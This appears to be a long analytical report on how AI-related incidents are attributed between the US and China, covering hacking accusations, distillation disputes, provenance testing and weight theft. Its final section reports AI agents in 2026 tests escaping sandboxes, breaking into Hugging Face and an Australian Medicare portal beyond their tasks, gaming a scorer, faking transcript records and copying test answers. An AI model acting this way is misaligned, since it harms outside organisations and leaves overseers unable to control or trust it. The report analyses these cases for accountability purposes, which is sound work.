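Graham also used the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He said that the hackers needed an American model because the restrictions worked, and that Anthropic could catch them only because they were using its servers. The argument is plausible, but it gave Beijing a reason to see the report as part of a campaign against China's AI industry.

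### Harbin and the time service

In early April 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and a partner laboratory reported that 63.24 per cent of the traced cyberattacks on February's Asian Winter Games in Harbin came from the United States, according to Global Times (2025). On 15 April the Harbin police put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list. Cui (2025) reported in *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* that the attacks had targeted the Games' systems for registration, travel and competition entry, along with energy, water, transport and telecommunications in the surrounding province. The police also said that two American universities were involved.

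The 63 per cent figure is poor evidence against the NSA because it shows where the attacking computers were, and hackers routinely work through machines in other countries. The police themselves alleged that the NSA had bought internet addresses in various countries and rented servers anonymously in Europe and Asia. If so, someone else probably carried out most of the attacks from American addresses.

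The names were a more specific claim, but an Associated Press report in Newsday noted that the police did not explain how they got them. The US embassy in Beijing did not immediately respond. China may have been copying the American practice of publicly naming alleged hackers. The month before, the US Justice Department had announced action against 12 Chinese nationals over hacking, and American wanted posters of Chinese military hackers go back years. US prosecutors would have to prove their charges in court if a defendant appeared, but Chinese defendants rarely do.

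The AI claim came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company that took part in the investigation. Zhou said that AI had clearly written some of the attack code and that the attackers had used AI agents to probe many targets at once. He may have been right, since programmers were widely using AI to write code by early 2025. But he was inferring this from the code, without a model owner's logs, and China Daily's report of his remarks does not name a model. Proof that AI wrote the code would also not show who had asked for it.

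On 19 October the Ministry of State Security made a more detailed accusation, claiming "irrefutable evidence" that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which supplies the standard time that China's banks, power grid and telephone networks rely on. Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025) reports that the ministry said the NSA had been exploiting flaws in employees' mobile phones since 25 March 2022 and using stolen login details to enter the centre's computers since 18 April 2023. The ministry also alleged that the NSA had used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks, according to another Associated Press story, published by Fortune (2025).

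The ministry's post did not include the evidence, but China's national computer emergency response team published a technical analysis that specialists outside China could examine. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that neither China's allies nor private security firms had backed the claim. The NSA told the site that it "does not confirm nor deny" allegations about its operations. The US embassy criticised Chinese hacking without addressing the accusation.

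The accusation could still be true. The NSA does spy on China, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that it had broken into the systems of the Chinese company Huawei. A national time centre would be an attractive target for an intelligence agency preparing for war, and the NSA would refuse to comment whether or not it had attacked the centre. But a plausible motive isn't evidence of an attack, and neither is the Chinese ministry's supposed interest in the 30 targets in Anthropic's report.

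### A minister names two American models

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article about AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. As Martin noted, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own hacking.

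Western governments had issued similar warnings about advanced AI, so Chen's concern was ordinary, but naming the models could still matter later. If hackers used Claude Mythos to shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would already have read that the model threatens the country, which would make them even more likely to confuse an American model with the American government.

The article did not stop the two governments from agreeing on an incident channel later that month.

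### Whose evidence was better?

| | GTG-1002 | Harbin Games | Time service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | Anthropic | Harbin police, with state agencies and 360 | Ministry of State Security |
| Made public | An account of the attack; later, working hours and types of target | Share of attacks traced to the US; three names | Dates and methods; a separate technical analysis |
| Main gap | No indicators; evidence of state sponsorship mostly withheld | No explanation of how police found the names | No support from outside China |
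| Reply from the accused | "Accusations made without evidence" | No immediate reply from the US embassy | NSA would neither confirm nor deny |

Anthropic had the strongest evidence on what happened and which model was involved. It also published facts that weakened its own account, such as the low success rate and Claude's mistakes, and its employee answered questions about the case under oath. Western researchers were free to criticize the report and did so within a day. A Chinese researcher who publicly dismissed a Ministry of State Security accusation as marketing would be taking a serious personal risk, so silence from Chinese experts is weak evidence that they agree.

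The gap between the two sides is smaller on state direction. Anthropic, the Harbin police and the ministry all asked the public to trust evidence it could not fully see. The best American attributions do better. Several governments backed the advisory that Murray praised, and it included indicators that anyone could use. But those governments were mostly American allies, and Beijing is no more likely to accept their word than Washington is to accept 360's.

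### When a company accuses first

An accusation from a company gives both governments more room to avoid a confrontation than one from a president. The White House did not have to defend Anthropic's attribution, and Lin could say that he had not read the report. If Anthropic had turned out to be wrong, it could have published a correction, as it did for the speed of the requests. Trump could not have withdrawn his claim about the Wuhan laboratory nearly as easily.

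This only works if Beijing believes the company is speaking for itself. Anthropic had coordinated with the authorities, testified before Congress and called for tighter chip controls, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training their models on Claude's outputs. A Chinese official might understandably not regard it as a neutral source. It is also unclear whether the evidence Klein withheld came from US intelligence. If it did, the accusation was partly the government's. If not, Anthropic held a foreign state responsible without the kind of secret intelligence governments usually rely on to do so.

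Anthropic also had to explain how hackers came to misuse its own product, and being fooled by a well-funded state agency is less embarrassing than being fooled by a few students. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but not to assume that the company was lying, since it did report the students in Hunan.

Anthropic could have announced in September that someone was using Claude to attack organisations in several countries, published indicators that victims could check, and left the question of state sponsorship for later. The hackers would have learned something about how Anthropic had caught them, but Beijing would have found it harder to object because the company would not yet have accused China of anything.

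If Anthropic's staff discovered that a Claude account was attacking the Chinese port whose cranes had stopped, they could warn the port directly, or tell Washington and hope that American officials passed the warning to Beijing through the incident channel. The published terms of the September agreement do not cover what a company should do.

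## Accusations of copied and stolen AI models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation. OpenAI made similar complaints, and by September the US government had formally accused six Chinese companies. It was easier to identify those responsible than in the GTG-1002 espionage case, but less clear whether they had stolen anything.

To distil a strong model, a developer sends prompts to this "teacher", keeps the useful answers, and adjusts a "student" model until it gives similar ones. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it the same day. American officials often call both methods theft, but they differ in what the copier gets, which rules the copier breaks and what evidence is left.

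### Why distillation is hard to judge

After distillation, the owner still has the original model, undamaged, and may even have been paid for its answers. The loss is commercial, because a rival gets part of the benefit of the owner's research very cheaply, and nobody can say exactly how large a part.

The law gives the owner of a copied model limited help. Distillation is not illegal, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A developer who ignores these terms breaks a contract. Copyright offers no obvious remedy either, because a model's output has no copyright, as several AI experts pointed out in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s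 Kimi K3* (2026). Opening accounts under false names might break other laws, but a prosecutor would have to prove who opened them.

The technique is also ordinary. AI companies distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and academics distil other people's models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers describing the practice openly, which suggests they did not consider it theft. In one paper from 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

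American officials therefore object to the scale and concealment of the distillation, not to distillation itself. That distinction is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree, and the two governments have never agreed on where to draw the line. American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, because artists, authors and publishers are suing some of them for training models on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted.

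### DeepSeek, then three laboratories

The first big accusation followed the release of R1, a strong and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this but gave no details. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024.

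Outsiders had little evidence. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* recounts that researchers at the security firm Wallarm tricked DeepSeek's system into revealing its underlying instructions and thought these hinted at knowledge transferred from OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because by then the internet contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could pick up ChatGPT's habits without anyone intending it.

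OpenAI repeated the charge a year later. In a memo to US lawmakers, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days after that report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed three companies:

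| Company | Exchanges | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than one per cent of the total. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do.

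Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers, which makes the pattern hard to see from any single account. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly as many as a busy office worker might send.

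Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in each of its February attributions, again without defining the phrase. It said it was publishing the report to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it described the evidence without releasing the underlying records. There are good reasons to withhold the records, since they identify individuals and would help future distillers avoid detection. But without them, readers in Beijing could check very little of the evidence.

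### The White House joins in

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on 23 April 2026 accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Kratsios asked government and industry to share information and promised to look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. China's embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked them to raise the problem with other governments.

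The two governments also discussed the matter privately. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on real theft, but made no concrete commitment. This was still more than the public exchanges had produced.

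On 22 July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," and said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

Xian had a point, because nobody trains a large model from nothing in two weeks. But developers first build a model's general abilities in a long, expensive run called pretraining, then refine it for particular tasks in post-training, where another model's answers are most useful. Some of that refinement could happen in 15 days. Fable 5 was also available before 1 July, since eWeek mentions that access to it became restricted on 12 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records one distillation case involving its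 most advanced class of models, although its opening summary does not name the distiller. Fable might well have contributed to K3, but this evidence does not show how much of K3's quality came from it. Moonshot itself credited changes to the model's architecture.

### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Some news reports listed only four. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

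SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory's allegations against each firm. The agencies said, for example, that DeepSeek used answers from American models to train R1 and its predecessor V3, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for 5.6 million dollars, saying the figure left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

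The advisory was specific about methods and models, but some of its details closely match Anthropic's February report. Both describe MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and both describe prompts asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The three agencies may have confirmed these details themselves or repeated what Anthropic told them. If they repeated them, Anthropic is the only source for those points.

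The advisory's most diplomatically sensitive claim was that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this alleges the government knew what the firms were doing, not that it directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Even as US intelligence analysts use the word, "likely" leaves a lot of room for error.

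The claim is also vague about when the Chinese government knew. It knew of the allegations by September, because American officials had raised them in Chengdu two months earlier, but that does not show that anyone in government knew in late 2024. Reuters found Chinese policy documents that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. CyberScoop summarised the agencies' view as tacit encouragement without direction, which is consistent with those documents.

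One of the advisory's recommendations could itself cause disputes. It suggested that American companies give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, without telling the account holders. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing. If a degraded answer contributed to an accident at such a customer's factory in Guangdong, Beijing could cite an American government document recommending the practice.

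### The replies

China answered the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears," credited China's progress to its own efforts, and called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry was harsher, accusing Washington of using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that American firms use too, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

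These replies combine two defences, that the accusations are groundless and that everyone does it. A government can make both defences without contradiction if by "groundless" it means the conduct was not theft, but that leaves open whether the conduct took place. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP.

The accusations continued after the two governments agreed on the incident channel. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) described a narrower claim, that OpenAI had linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. That could mean its chief scientist or a contractor selling data on the side.

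The best evidence from inside the Chinese companies is anonymous. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person with knowledge of Moonshot said American safeguards had slowed its development and it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Another source said similar safeguards were partly responsible for delays at Z.AI. If that is true, distillation mattered to both companies. Two other people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, data and model design.

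### Testing whether one model came from another

Account records show who questioned a model, but not whether the answers were used to train another. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the original model in the one suspected of copying it.

One approach measures similarity of style. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Bitton and colleagues at Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise text by four families of models (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's). They accepted a result only when all three classifiers agreed. On test texts from those families, the accepted results were right 99.88 per cent of the time, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent.

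Copyleaks then reported that the classifiers had assigned 74.2 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. The low error rates do not apply to this figure, because the classifiers had not been trained to recognise DeepSeek and could only indicate which of the four families its writing resembled. Either distillation or training on web pages full of ChatGPT's prose would explain the resemblance.

A second approach tests whether someone built one model by modifying another's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), gave two models the same prompts and counted how often both chose the same next word. If the pair agreed significantly more often than models known to be unrelated, the test classified one as a derivative of the other. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it flagged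 80 to 90 per cent of all related pairs.

Those models had at most 4 billion parameters (individual weights), while Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion. The test also doesn't address accusations of distillation, because a distilled model has its own weights and need not match its teacher word for word. The share of flagged models that are really copies also depends on how common copying is. If one in ten suspected models is a copy, a test that catches 85 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models would flag 85 copies and 45 other models out of 1,000 suspects, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

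Owners can also watermark their models' text in advance by making the models slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on such text inherits a faint trace of this preference. When the student's weights were open, they could detect the trace even if only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and colleagues removed the trace by rewriting the training data, among other methods, and the student still learned from its teacher. A laboratory willing to run thousands of fake accounts could probably rewrite its training data too.

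Fingerprints are better suited to stolen weights. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and anyone who copies the weights also copies that response. To prove ownership, however, the owner must reveal the question, and the thief can then block it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with about 2 billion parameters without noticeably harming its performance. An owner with that many can reveal a few to try to convince a sceptical government and keep the rest secret.

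None of these tests can detect intent. A watermark in a Chinese model would show that it had learned from an American model's text, even if its developer had bought the text from a data vendor without asking where it came from. The tests also can't show that an official ordered, approved or knew of the training. Investigators would need messages, contracts or witnesses to show that.

Distillation also complicates the second of the four attribution questions, which AI model ran the tool. Anthropic warned in September that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, Ruberry reported. If someone used GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, US officials would call it a Chinese model. Chinese officials could reply that, according to the US government's own advisory, Z.AI had trained its models on answers from GPT and Claude.

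### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models, including at organisations outside the AI industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

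The closest public cases to the theft of a model are leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the weights of a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer and said the leaked copy carried a watermark. Neither model was the most advanced of its time, and the leaks did not require a foreign spy.

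In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI and read employees' discussions on an internal messaging system, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to The New York Times. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. They may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check until the newspaper reported the breach more than a year later.

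### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-tested accusation of AI theft for China's benefit is against Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked at Google on the software that runs its data centres. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets and added economic espionage charges in 2025. The case does not involve model weights.

According to the prosecution, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The PDFs totalled more than 2,000 pages and described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he wanted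 to help China build computing infrastructure as good as the best in the world. Prosecutors also said he had let a colleague scan his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China.

Ding's lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could read the documents, so they were not really secret. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco rejected that defence and convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

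The trial let Ding challenge the accusations against him in ways the accused companies have not been able to. Prosecutors had to show their evidence to the defence, his lawyers could question witnesses, and a conviction required all 12 jurors to find him guilty beyond reasonable doubt. But the verdict came nearly two years after the first indictment, and the trial was possible only because Ding was in California.

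Ding's conviction for economic espionage also did not establish that the Chinese government directed the theft. Under US law, the offence requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one, but not that the government asked for the theft or knew about it. Ding's application to the Shanghai programme was good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what anyone in Beijing had told him to do.

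### Insider, criminal, state or careless developer

If a leading model's weights leaked, investigators would have many possible routes to consider. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and breaking into the hardware.

Suppose the weights of an American model appear on a file-sharing site, and the developer's logs show that someone copied them using an employee's login. The employee might have done it for money or on principle. A criminal might have bought the password, and so might an intelligence service, which would have good reason to pose as a criminal. The developer might also have given hundreds of people access to files that only five needed, in which case carelessness made the copying possible, whoever did it. More than one of these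 explanations can be true, since an intelligence service can recruit an insider at a careless company.

The time of the copying would be weak evidence, as the working hours were in the GTG-1002 case. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 750 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about two hours at 100 megabytes per second. The thief could also spread the copying over weeks and hide it in ordinary traffic.

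A fingerprint could show that the files came from the developer, but every full copy would carry the same one. The developer could narrow the search by giving each cloud provider and customer a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy would show whose it was. The developer would have to do this before the theft, and the mark would not identify the person who copied the files.

The developer would be investigating itself and would control the logs. A foreign state would be the least embarrassing culprit for it, as it was for Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case. The accused government would have an equally strong reason to blame a disgruntled employee. Once the weights were on the internet, anyone could run the model, so a later attack using it might have no connection to whoever took it.

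## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers while taking tests or doing research tasks. The agents went further than their operators intended. Nobody seems to have ordered the intrusions, but they could still look like espionage to the victims.

### Hugging Face looks for its attacker

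Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model they ran on. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker and blocked the work. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the six Chinese firms that US agencies would accuse of distillation in September. The company was American, as were the AI agents that turned out to be responsible for the attack.

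OpenAI did not realise at first that the agents were its own. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI told the public the next day.

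The two companies solved the case within hours by comparing details that only someone involved could have known. They could do this because they were on good terms and neither had accused the other of anything.

The agents had reached the internet through flaws in a program that OpenAI used to supply them with approved software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been warned. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the program, so they took it offline and made changes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day. This looks like carelessness, but a suspicious government might think OpenAI wanted its agents to break out, because it saw them doing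 so and let them continue.

### What OpenAI let outsiders see

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report. Fortune (2026) reported that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank about how they worked and what they could not check in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

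The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice as they found gaps in the data. They took no payment, though they used about 400,000 dollars' worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and depended on what the company gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way
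- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls, but not their main conclusions.

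They tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The check was sensible, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. They had instructions to break into a test program through one specified flaw. Many of these tasks were accidentally impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised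 the attack was outside their assigned task.

Hugging Face had inferred a slightly different motive, that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Its own timeline, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside service the agent had used. The inference was close, but logs of actions are only indirect evidence of motive, and OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning.

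At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones. The three of them also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that the model had lied but were not confident they would have noticed.

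Their report came out six weeks after the attack ended. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. That is a reasonable time for an investigation, but far too long for a president who has to answer reporters' questions the same afternoon.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to report an intrusion in Australia by an agent it had asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get private data from a health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal blocked it, but it went on to read both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent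 hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government called the impact low.

Emails and text messages that the minister Katy Gallagher released on 23 November show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion during a review of old tests |
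| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |

OpenAI waited at least four weeks to send the news to the government, which then took nine days to pass it to its own leader. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

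Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI had also treated the intrusion as a matter for technical staff. OpenAI now notifies victims even when it has only partial information, and it told the state of New South Wales about a newer intrusion within 48 hours.

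Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The article does not name the organisations, so some may be Chinese.

### Other companies, and a government

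Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no Australian cases, but its agents have hacked other organisations' websites. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three unnamed companies during a hacking test in May. A Meta model has also misbehaved in a similar way.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). If one of those organisations had been Chinese, Britain would have had to persuade Beijing that it had not directed an attack by agents its own government was running.

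Journalists can also misidentify the operator. In August, Avcioglu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment run by AISI, but according to Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Frontier Security had run the test using AISI's free software. A setting left the internet connection open, and K3 went online and copied the answers (The Next Web, 2026). K3 did not hack anyone. If it had broken into a British hospital, people would probably have blamed China because the model was Chinese, even though an American company was running the test and nobody had told the model to attack.

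Companies do not always disclose these incidents. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

On 25 September, the day the White House announced the incident channel with China, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. It found further activity aimed at other agencies, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Researchers could not always tell whose agents were responsible,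 even though the target was the US government and an American company was helping.

### If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry

If OpenAI's agent had instead entered a statistics portal at China's National Health Commission, the commission's engineers would have seen a foreign intruder try several ways in, read files it had no right to see, and create a small test file on the server, as the agent did in Australia. Hackers often create such files to check whether they can come back.

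They would then have heard nothing for 12 weeks, and OpenAI would have known for at least the last four. Kwon gave an ordinary reason for waiting, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. Chinese officials would also want to know when OpenAI had told Washington. If it had done so in August, the US government would have kept the secret too. Otherwise, American officials might first have heard about the intrusion from Beijing, and their true denials would have sounded false.

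OpenAI would say that its agent had acted without instructions. The Hugging Face investigation is the best available test of whether a company could prove that:

| What OpenAI would need to show | What the Hugging Face investigators had | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the agents to attack the victim | The agents' tasks and transcripts | OpenAI selected and supplied them |
| The agents had another motive | Written reasoning and messages about fooling the scorer | An AI model did most of the reading; some records were fake |
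| Training had not taught them to attack | Almost nothing; this was outside the investigation | OpenAI withheld some details of the training |
| No government had asked for the attack | Nothing; this was not one of their questions | Transcripts could not settle it |

The evidence of motive is better than one might expect. An intelligence service would be very unlikely to invent tens of thousands of messages about cheating on a test as a cover story. Some of the evidence also came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face said it had cut off the intruder on 13 July, the same day the transcripts showed the agents losing access.

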